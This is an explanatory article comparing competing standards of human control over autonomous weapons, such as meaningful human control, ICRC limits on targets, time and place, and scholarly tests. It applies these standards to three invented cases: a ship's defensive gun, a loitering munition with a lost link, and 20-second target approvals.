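# What competing standards of human control over autonomous weapons actually require

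## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and how to compare standards of control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some warships carry guns that work this way against incoming missiles, and a landmine is a crude example. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and there is wide agreement that people must keep some control over the use of force.

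The competing standards of human control sound alike, but they put different duties on the people who design, order and operate a weapon. United States policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, wants legal limits on targets, time and place. In September 2026, states adopted a text that uses "control and human judgement".

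### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do, regardless of the technology inside them. The 2026 Geneva text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, as Aurel Sari reports in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Identifying means picking something out of the sensor data as a possible target, selecting means settling on it as the thing to strike, and engaging means applying force to it. States still disagree about exactly what this definition covers.

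The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons only by the functions of selecting and engaging targets. Its examples of weapons that fit this functional definition include mines, the fast-firing guns that protect ships, the systems that protect vehicles against incoming projectiles, and some loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that circle over an area until they find something to hit. None of these requires artificial intelligence. A missile that steers itself to a building does not count if a person selected the building, however advanced the missile's navigation. Software that only helps people decide what to attack also falls outside the definition.

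Current use is narrower than the definition. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under the watch of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC worries that these constraints are loosening as militaries develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions and use autonomous weapons against more types of target.

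### Target profiles

An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a description that it compares with what its sensors detect. The profile may be a shape, a heat pattern, a radar signal, a speed and direction of travel, or a combination of these. In Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, the presenter explains that a machine detects a pattern that someone has labelled as a target and does not recognise a person as a person. The pattern can be as complex as the way a body moves or as simple as a weight of more than a few kilograms.

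According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon hits the correct object only if the target profile corresponds to something the law allows people to attack, the sensor picks up the relevant features accurately, the software or fuse responds to them reliably, and the strike lands where it should. An enemy can interfere with several of these steps by hacking or by feeding the sensors false signals. Some profiles are also much safer for civilians than others. The ICRC contrasts a profile based on the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians may closely match.

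The user of the weapon may therefore not know which object it will strike, or when or where. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* treats this as the key feature of the category: people decide first, and sensor processing then determines the object, time and place. The user has approved a set of possible strikes, which grows with the area the weapon covers, the length of time it operates and the number of things that resemble the target profile. The ICRC (2019) similarly told the Geneva negotiators that the user's uncertainty becomes more serious as the surroundings get more complex and the weapon gets more freedom in time and space.

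### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control often sort weapons by a person's role in the cycle of finding a target and firing. With a person "in the loop", someone must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a person "on the loop", the weapon fires by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With people "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after activation. The first two differ in what happens if the person does nothing, because only the weapon with someone on the loop will still fire.

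Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's position but leave out what the person knows, how long they have to decide, and whether they can realistically refuse. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives an invented example. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The arrangement looked like a person in the loop because the drone asked for approval, but it fired without waiting for an answer. Even if it had waited, the operator would have had only fifteen seconds to judge the vehicle and its surroundings.

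The Modern War Institute article also describes weaknesses in supervision. A person may be unable to keep pace with the machine, especially when watching several at once, and may lose concentration during hours when nothing happens. An operator may also respond differently to a display that reads "95 per cent probability that this is an enemy" than to one that reads "5 per cent probability that it is not", although the two carry the same information. Trabucco offers these as reasons for doubt and reports no measurements.

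The label "out of the loop" can also mislead. Suppose a commander studies an empty stretch of sea, chooses a weapon that responds only to one class of warship, and lets it run for ten minutes with no means of recall. People are out of the loop during those ten minutes, but the commander's decision may be better informed than a hasty approval.

### The three rules of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its rules apply most directly to the choice of a target.

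Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, meet this test by their nature, while others meet it only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which may be attacked only while it is used that way. People change status even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, becomes protected at once, and to a sensor, laying down a rifle may look much like raising one. Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack not directed at a specific military objective.

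Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker judges this before each attack, using the information available at the time. The expected harm and the expected advantage can both change within hours as civilians move and the battle develops.

Precautions are the practical duties that support the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once they can see that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. In the ICRC's view, the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse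 an attacker from taking a precaution. If another weapon would have left time to intervene and spare civilians, the rule may require the attacker to use that one.

Autonomous weapons make all three rules harder to apply because a person's last decision may come long before the strike. Lawyers disagree about whether each strike counts as a separate attack, and about whether an attack starts when the weapon is activated or only when something triggers it. The ICRC argues that each engagement is an attack and that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment. On this reading, a commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints.

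People also disagree about what it means to direct an attack at a "specific" military objective when the weapon works from a target profile. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on compliance with the law, SIPRI (2023), some argue that a class of targets is specific enough, while others disagree. If a class is enough, a commander can lawfully aim at "enemy tanks in this valley". Otherwise, many uses of autonomous weapons are legally doubtful from the start.

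The underlying question is whether the law requires human control at all. The ICRC holds that the rules presuppose human judgement, because nobody can reduce surrender or excessive harm to values in a target profile. Trabucco argues in the Modern War Institute article that the law does not explicitly require human control, only that the weapon and its use comply with the law. A standard of control therefore spells out existing duties for the ICRC, but for those who share Trabucco's reading it is mainly a policy choice that a state can reject without breaking the law.

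### Legal reviews and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions (and the source of the campaign group's name), obliges each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* adds that reviewers must examine the doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures under which troops will use the weapon, as well as the hardware.

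For an autonomous weapon, the reviewers need to understand and predict how it will behave in normal or expected use. The ICRC maintains that a state must repeat the review if the weapon's functioning later changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, for instance through machine learning. Reviewers assess whether a type of weapon is lawful in expected conditions, so a commander cannot rely on their review to determine whether a particular attack is lawful.

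International talks on common rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created the GGE, a Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The GGE drafts by consensus, so one determined state can block a sentence. In November 2026 a CCW conference gave it a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left open whether that instrument will be binding (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

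### Six questions to put to any standard

Competing standards of human control are easier to compare when each is broken into parts. The same six questions apply to all of them.

- What must people control? It could be each strike, the weapon throughout its operation, or only the effects of using it.
- Who must do the controlling? Designers fix what a weapon can respond to, commanders decide where and when to use it, and operators watch it run. A duty that falls on all of them together may in practice fall on none.
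- At what moment? Control can come during design, during planning, at activation, or between activation and the strike. A standard that accepts control at the design stage permits weapons that a standard focused on the last few seconds would exclude.
- To what degree? Most of the famous adjectives sit here, "meaningful" and "appropriate" among them. The useful follow-up is how much information, time and power to refuse the person must have.
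- How does anyone show it? Test results, training records, legal reviews and logs of what an operator saw are all possible evidence. It also matters whether an outsider ever gets to see them.
- What follows if control is missing? The answer may be a ban on the weapon, a halt to the attack, a senior official's signature on an exception, or nothing at all.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show what the answers mean in practice.

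Case A is a warship's defensive gun, set to automatic mode against incoming missiles. The gun detects, tracks and fires by itself, and a sailor at a console can stop it. Sari (2026) describes a real gun of this kind, the American Phalanx system, as needing no operator input during an engagement, from the search for a target to the check on whether it has been destroyed. The sailor is on the loop but has little time to act, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. Legally, the case is still fairly straightforward, because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and will not turn into a civilian object on the way. The remaining danger is that something else, such as an aircraft, matches the profile. Much of the protection therefore comes from the narrow target and where the gun is used, supplemented by the sailor's ability to stop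 it.

Case B is a loitering munition. A commander launches it to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours and strike anything that matches the profile "armoured vehicle". After ten minutes its data link fails. The munition keeps searching for the remaining 110 minutes, and nobody can see what it has found or call it off. The failure puts a person who could have stopped the munition out of the loop, although the weapon and the order are the same.

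Tanks and armoured personnel carriers are military objectives by nature, which counts in the commander's favour, but the munition responds to anything that resembles one. In a closely parallel case, the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to set a weapon to engage troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It says the same of activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off. The legality of Case B therefore depends heavily on what the commander knew at launch about other traffic in the square, and on whether that knowledge would still be accurate two hours later. Because the link is lost, the commander also cannot cancel an attack that has gone wrong. For weapons that leave the user no way to intervene, the ICRC would require a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon.

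Case C involves no autonomous weapon, at least under the ICRC's definition. Software recommends targets, an analyst approves them at 20 seconds each, or 180 an hour, and other people carry out the strikes. A person is in the loop for every target, which by the usual labels is the strongest control of the three cases. IHL still requires the attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target. Twenty seconds might be enough if the analyst is confirming colleagues' checks of the intelligence, but it is hard to see how it could be enough if this is the only check.

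Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are rules for them. An earlier draft of the Geneva text instead extended its description of autonomous weapons to systems that need "only nominal human input after activation", a clause Article 36 welcomed as a guard against loopholes. To apply the clause to Case C, a lawyer would have to treat the software and the weapon as one system and then show that 20 seconds of human attention is nominal input, for which the clause gave no test.

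## Meaningful human control and the tests proposed for it

Meaningful human control is the best known of the competing standards, and many people have tried to define it. Its supporters agree that a person must do more than be present when a weapon fires, but they disagree about what else the person must do, so the same weapon can pass one proposed test and fail another.

### Article 36's proposal

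The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had considered this legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), replied that a bare promise of human control was not enough. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so on a loose reading every weapon is under human control.

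Article 36 therefore called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with at least three elements:

- Information. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there, both immediately and in the longer term.
- Action. A person must start the attack by a positive action.
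- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several target objects. But Article 36 argues that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. Evidence that control had failed would include an operator who could not explain why the system proposed a target, a strike that no human action started, or an inquiry that found nobody accountable.

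Trabucco, in the Modern War Institute article, objects to all three elements. The first objection is that existing law already requires attackers to gather information about the target. This is only partly right, because the duty to verify targets does not specifically mention a machine's reasons for proposing one. Trabucco also argues that requiring a positive human action for each attack removes the speed that makes autonomy attractive, but the standard's supporters accept that loss. The third objection is that accountability comes after the attack, so it does not affect how the weapon behaves. However, people who expect to face consequences may take more care beforehand, as Article 36's director argued three years later.

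### Roff and Moyes: control before, during and after an attack

Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36 and coined the phrase, developed it with the researcher Heather Roff in a briefing paper for the 2016 Geneva meeting. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear understanding of the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. They derive four elements:

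- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves within known limits, avoids catastrophic failure when it malfunctions, and lets users find out what goals and reasoning led to its actions.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible. Someone must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. A person, another system or a process may provide the later intervention, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.
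- There is accountability "to a certain standard". Identifiable people know that they will face consequences, and so do the organisations that produce the system.

Roff and Moyes spread these elements over three periods. Before hostilities, designers, buyers and trainers build control into the weapon and the rules for its use. During hostilities, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do at a particular place and time. Afterwards, investigators and courts establish who was responsible.

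Under their strictest rule, which applies to the fighting itself, a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a person orders it to, and each attack needs its own human legal judgement. An order from a general running a campaign does not satisfy this rule, because control has to exist at the tactical level, where people decide on particular attacks.

A weapon would fail the test if its behaviour in the field differed from its behaviour in testing, if the commander's intelligence was out of date at activation, if the means of stopping it worked too slowly to prevent harm, or if it began a second attack without a new order. The last failure is hard to identify because, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge, "attack" has no practical definition. Nobody has settled how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last. Roff and Moyes worry that the use of autonomous weapons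 will broaden the term until the commander can no longer predict the outcome of a single "attack".

Roff has since complained, in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), that people misread the idea. She writes that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules, not physical control over the weapon. Her example is an autonomous combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses enemy threats, chooses a munition, fires it and flies home. She thinks the aircraft could be completely permissible under this standard, but might also fail it. One way to decide, under the 2016 rule, is to count the separate attacks the aircraft carries out on a single order.

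### Horowitz and Scharre: informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, published by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, took existing military practice as their starting point. They looked at how people control the weapons that armed forces already use, and drew out three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
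- Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

To show what the definition excludes, they describe a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no information about the target or the consequences. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and knows about the target only through sensors and computers, but still combines that information with other knowledge to judge whether to fire.

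Horowitz and Scharre think that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. They apply this argument to a stricter test set out in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. The test requires "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

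Human control would fail their test if the operator approved strikes by reflex, lacked the information to judge whether a strike was lawful, or used the weapon in conditions for which nobody had tested it or trained the crew. They also want the test to prevent cases in which a weapon malfunctions and nobody is held responsible. They cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

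This test is weak because it adds little to existing law. Operators have enough information when they can judge whether the strike is lawful, which IHL already requires. Because the test's components come from current practice, they are unlikely to rule any of it out. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle or a way of making sure people follow existing ones, and whether it applies to the rules of engagement, the individual attack or the design of the weapon.

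### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their test on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia causes their own behaviour but lacks the control that responsibility requires, because even a strong reason to act differently would not change what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon and the people around it as one decision-making mechanism, which must meet two conditions.

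The tracking condition says that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make this precise, they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. The system tracks P only if both of these are true:

- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
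- If children were not present, the system would not register that they were.

The system must also respond to changes in people's reasons. If the commander's reasons for striking no longer held, for example, the system would have to change its behaviour.

Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A tester can look for the same fault in a weapon by changing one fact at a time. The weapon fails if its behaviour stays the same when a morally relevant fact changes, or if an irrelevant detail such as the background alters it.

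The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Tracing fails because no one meets both requirements, even though everyone acted in good faith. Investigators could find such a failure by comparing what each person knew about the weapon with what they believed they would be held responsible for.

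Neither condition requires an operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that the robotic systems of their time would fail if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, but that simplifying the surroundings can sometimes satisfy the tracking condition. For example, they say a self-driving car that cannot interact safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane.

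They also accept an uncomfortable consequence of their account, that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway has meaningful human control over it. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the attack traces back to a person who understood it. The two conditions therefore identify who is in control, but whether the attack is permissible is a legal question.

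### Amoroso and Tamburrini: three roles and five levels

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) identifies three roles for people. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", a person remains legally answerable if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

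They illustrate the problem of accountability with the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. If the munition then strikes, the commander can say the situation was unforeseeable, and the manufacturer and programmers can say much the same. A war crime conviction requires intent or knowledge, so it may be impossible to convict anyone.

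To turn the roles into rules, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- Level 1: a person selects the target and initiates the attack.
- Level 2: a program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
- Level 3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- Level 4: a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
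- Level 5: a program selects and engages targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. A state may use a lower level of control only under an internationally agreed exception. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule that sets the level of control according to the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works.

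Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider Level 4 only for weapons that exclusively defend against objects. Level 3 might be enough for planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts. They reject Level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. The Red Cross proposes limits on targets, time and place but no comparable default, so a weapon it does not prohibit may remain lawful where Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it.

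They argue that armed forces have not always accepted even limited offensive autonomy. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself within an area the operator had set. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person pick out the target with a laser.

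An inspector could establish the level at which a weapon operates and check whether an agreed exception covers it. Failures in the three roles are harder to detect, because a person may have a veto but lack the time or information to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that people trust machines too readily when their only job is to override them, and therefore also require designs that operators can understand, explanations of why the machine proposes a target, and training in the weapon's limits.

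### The tests applied to the three cases

The table applies the tests to the ship's gun, the loitering munition and the targeting software described earlier. The verdicts are inferences from the published conditions, except that Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept defensive guns and Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss them.

| Test | Case A: ship's gun | Case B: munition with a lost link | Case C: 20-second approvals |
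|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if switching the gun on counts as starting the attack | Probably fails, because the information goes out of date | Fails if the analyst does not know why the software chose the target |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes for one raid, but a later raid may need a new order | Fails unless a built-in process can intervene | Fails if the analyst lacks a clear understanding |
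| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Can pass if the commander knew enough at launch | Depends on earlier checks by other people |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the gun reliably distinguishes missiles from aircraft and someone meets the tracing condition | Probably fails tracking, but may pass tracing | Fails if approvals do not respond to the facts |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Acceptable at Level 4 once states agree an exception | Fails, even before the link is lost | Probably fails as Level 3 without a suitable exception |

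The tests mostly accept Case A, but for different reasons. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have such defensive systems, and people control them by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them and supervising them. Roff and Moyes's rule against moving between attacks is harder to apply. If the gun stays on overnight and shoots at two raids six hours apart, applying the rule requires deciding whether this was one attack or two. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's demand for time to deliberate would rule out the gun.

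Case B produces the clearest disagreement. Suppose the commander has excellent intelligence that the whole 100 square kilometres contains only enemy armour. Horowitz and Scharre could accept the launch with or without the link, because they do not require a weapon to be recallable. Roff and Moyes require some means of timely intervention, which the munition loses when the link fails. A designer could meet their requirement by making the munition disarm itself at that point. This would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would require a person to choose or at least approve the target, not just have a right to veto it, because the munition is an offensive weapon that selects vehicles with people inside. Depending on the test, then, the manufacturer could leave the munition as it is, add a self-disarming mechanism or remove its ability to attack without approval.

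The tracking condition exposes another problem with Case B. If a ceasefire begins after forty minutes, the commander has a new reason not to strike, but the munition cannot respond to it. Yet the munition would closely track the reasons of a commander who did not care who was in the vehicles and wanted to hit anything that looked armoured. This criminal commander may therefore have meaningful control that a careful one lacks.

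In Case C, approval alone does not satisfy any of the tests. Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum time, since a pilot may legitimately decide in seconds, and they let people rely on colleagues' decisions, though not blindly. Twenty seconds could therefore be enough if other people had already examined the target properly. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for planned attacks does not apply if the software chose the targets, because it depends on people having chosen them earlier.

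A supervisor could test tracking in this case by secretly inserting targets known to be civilian into the analyst's queue, with safeguards to prevent any strike, and counting how many the analyst rejects. If the analyst approves them at the same rate as the other targets, the human check adds no protection.

### The vagueness objection

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to regulate anything. Their objection can be set out as an argument:

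1. There is no agreed threshold at which control becomes meaningful.
2. There is no agreement about what people must control.
3. There is no agreement about who must hold the control.
4. Without these, nobody can tell compliance from violation, and a state can describe almost any practice as meaningful human control.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) raised the threshold problem early, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which calls "meaningful" an inherently subjective concept because people give different meanings to the same facts. Roff and Moyes concede that it may be hard to specify how much of each of their elements is sufficient.

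UNIDIR also replies that a vague standard can become more precise through use. Treaties on the laws of war prohibit "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either term. Similarly, in ordinary law, no statute lists everything that counts as "reasonable" care, but courts have clarified its meaning by deciding cases.

The comparison with "reasonable" supports the standard only if states disclose how they apply it. Courts publish their reasons, but Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that Britain kept both its weapons reviews and its rules of engagement secret. If states decide in private what counts as meaningful control, outsiders cannot learn from those decisions or challenge them.

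Article 36 specified that people must control individual attacks. But UNIDIR found that others were already using "meaningful human control" without this qualification, so it could mean control over attacks, weapons or the functions of selecting and engaging targets. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, finds ambiguity in the original proposal too. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), he notes that Article 36 first presented the phrase as a requirement for attacks and then used it to identify the weapons that Britain should not develop.

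The confusion continues in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a survey of European approaches, which defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, a weapon that meets the standard is not an autonomous weapon, so a rule requiring autonomous weapons to meet it would amount to a ban. Roff and Moyes address the confusion by keeping the individual attack as the unit of control and resisting attempts to broaden that unit. This makes the requirement clearer, but the requirement still needs a practical definition of an attack.

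Proposals differ on who should hold control. UNIDIR reports that some think good design is enough, while others want an operator to make every critical decision. The Dutch government has placed control in the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the state would then still have a duty to protect civilians, but nobody could influence events after launch.

One reply is that control can be shared. Horowitz and Scharre hold each person responsible for their own decisions and do not require everyone in the chain to have complete information. The tracing condition is stricter, because at least one person must understand the system and accept that they may be blamed for what it does. This makes it harder for a group to divide the work until nobody is responsible for the result.

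Another reply is that the vagueness is useful. Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" mainly signals that states still need to work out what kind of control is necessary. According to Roff's CERL essay, Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" meant to get states to negotiate. The phrase served that purpose, but this defence is weaker after more than a decade of talks, and Roff herself complains of "sliding goal posts". The United States, which prefers the word "judgment", has consistently opposed fixed formulations such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Roff argued in late 2016 that the American wording and meaningful human control are essentially equivalent.

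States have since proposed more detailed elements of human control in their submissions for a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, and Zamani's Lieber Institute article summarises them. Under these proposals, people should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise the judgement that IHL requires. They should also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, restrict the duration, area and scale of its use, change its objectives, and interrupt or deactivate it.

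This list is much easier to check than the bare phrase. In Case B, for example, nobody can interrupt the munition after the link fails. But Zamani points out that the item on judgement refers back to IHL without saying whether new rules are needed, and that the list does not distinguish between a munition that cannot return after launch and a system that plans whole operations. The vagueness objection is therefore stronger against the phrase on its own than against a detailed test, but states would still have to agree on which test to adopt.

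### Proposals to widen or replace the phrase

Recent proposals either spread control across more people and stages or replace the word "meaningful". Zamani would use the standard mainly to shape institutions, through regular legal reviews and through rules that ban some weapons and restrict others. He doubts it can work as a test on the battlefield. His approach suits tasks that people can do slowly and in advance, but it gives little guidance to the sailor in Case A or the analyst in Case C.

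Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements made throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data, the software architecture and what the operator will see. Commanders set the limits of a mission, and operators guide, observe or stop the weapon. In some ways, operators have the least control of the three. The article recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

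This would answer part of the vagueness objection, because it identifies the people responsible at each stage. It would not settle how much judgement is enough, and the article leaves open which levels of autonomy suit which uses. A state could also add up many small contributions and call the total meaningful control. In Case B, careful choices of training data would not help anyone discover that a bus full of civilians had entered the search area after launch. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control, as a basis for practical policies.

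Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" control with "mindful" control. He argues that the existing standard is too passive, because an army can install a means of stopping a weapon without requiring anyone to think about using it. Mindful control requires the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to consider whether bias, stress or missing information is affecting their judgement. An interface could support this by making the user check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has similarly proposed "meaningful human deliberation".

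The proposal directly addresses the analyst in Case C, who could satisfy a formal approval requirement while barely thinking. It fits Case A less well, because Holland Michel says nobody can rush a mindful act and the sailor may have only ten seconds. The mindful decision would have to come earlier, when someone decides to put the gun in automatic mode. In Case B, it would also have to come earlier, when the commander decides to launch.

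Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable but gives no measure, and an investigator cannot directly observe whether an operator was paying attention. He concedes it may be too late to change the accepted wording. As an alternative, he suggests that investigators judge a user's conduct against a reasonable standard of mindfulness, for example by asking whether the user trusted the machine uncritically. Logs of what the user saw, which sources they checked and how long they took would provide some evidence. "Mindful" would then acquire its meaning case by case, as defenders of "meaningful" expect of their term.

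## Control by limits on targets, time and place

The ICRC wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict what the rest may attack, where and for how long. This approach avoids the argument over which adjective to put before "control". Tighter limits leave a commander fewer possible strikes to assess in advance. An outsider can also check how large the search area was without knowing what the commander was thinking.

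### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC has asked states for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but for six years it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 it decided that they should be law. The position of the ICRC (2021) calls for:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
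- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- restrictions on all other autonomous weapons, covering the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the situation, and people's ability to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time.

A weapon can be unpredictable because of its design. If it uses machine learning, for example, nobody may be able to explain how it arrives at its output, or its targeting may change during use. A well-understood weapon can also become unpredictable if its user does not know how darkness, weather or enemy deception will affect its sensors. Under the ICRC's later paper on the law, users must predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". The ICRC expects some swarms to fail this test, because weapons acting together may behave in ways nobody can reliably forecast.

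In 2021 the ICRC gave military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, as an example of how states might limit targets. In the later paper, it proposes making them the only permitted targets and adds a cap on the number of engagements. But it asks for supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible", with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback.

In August 2026, as the Geneva negotiators prepared for their final session, the ICRC endorsed their draft as a basis for a treaty and asked for two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It also proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a restriction that had appeared in earlier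 drafts but was later removed. The text that states agreed that September does include some limits on use, and the United States directive has its own constraints on time and area.

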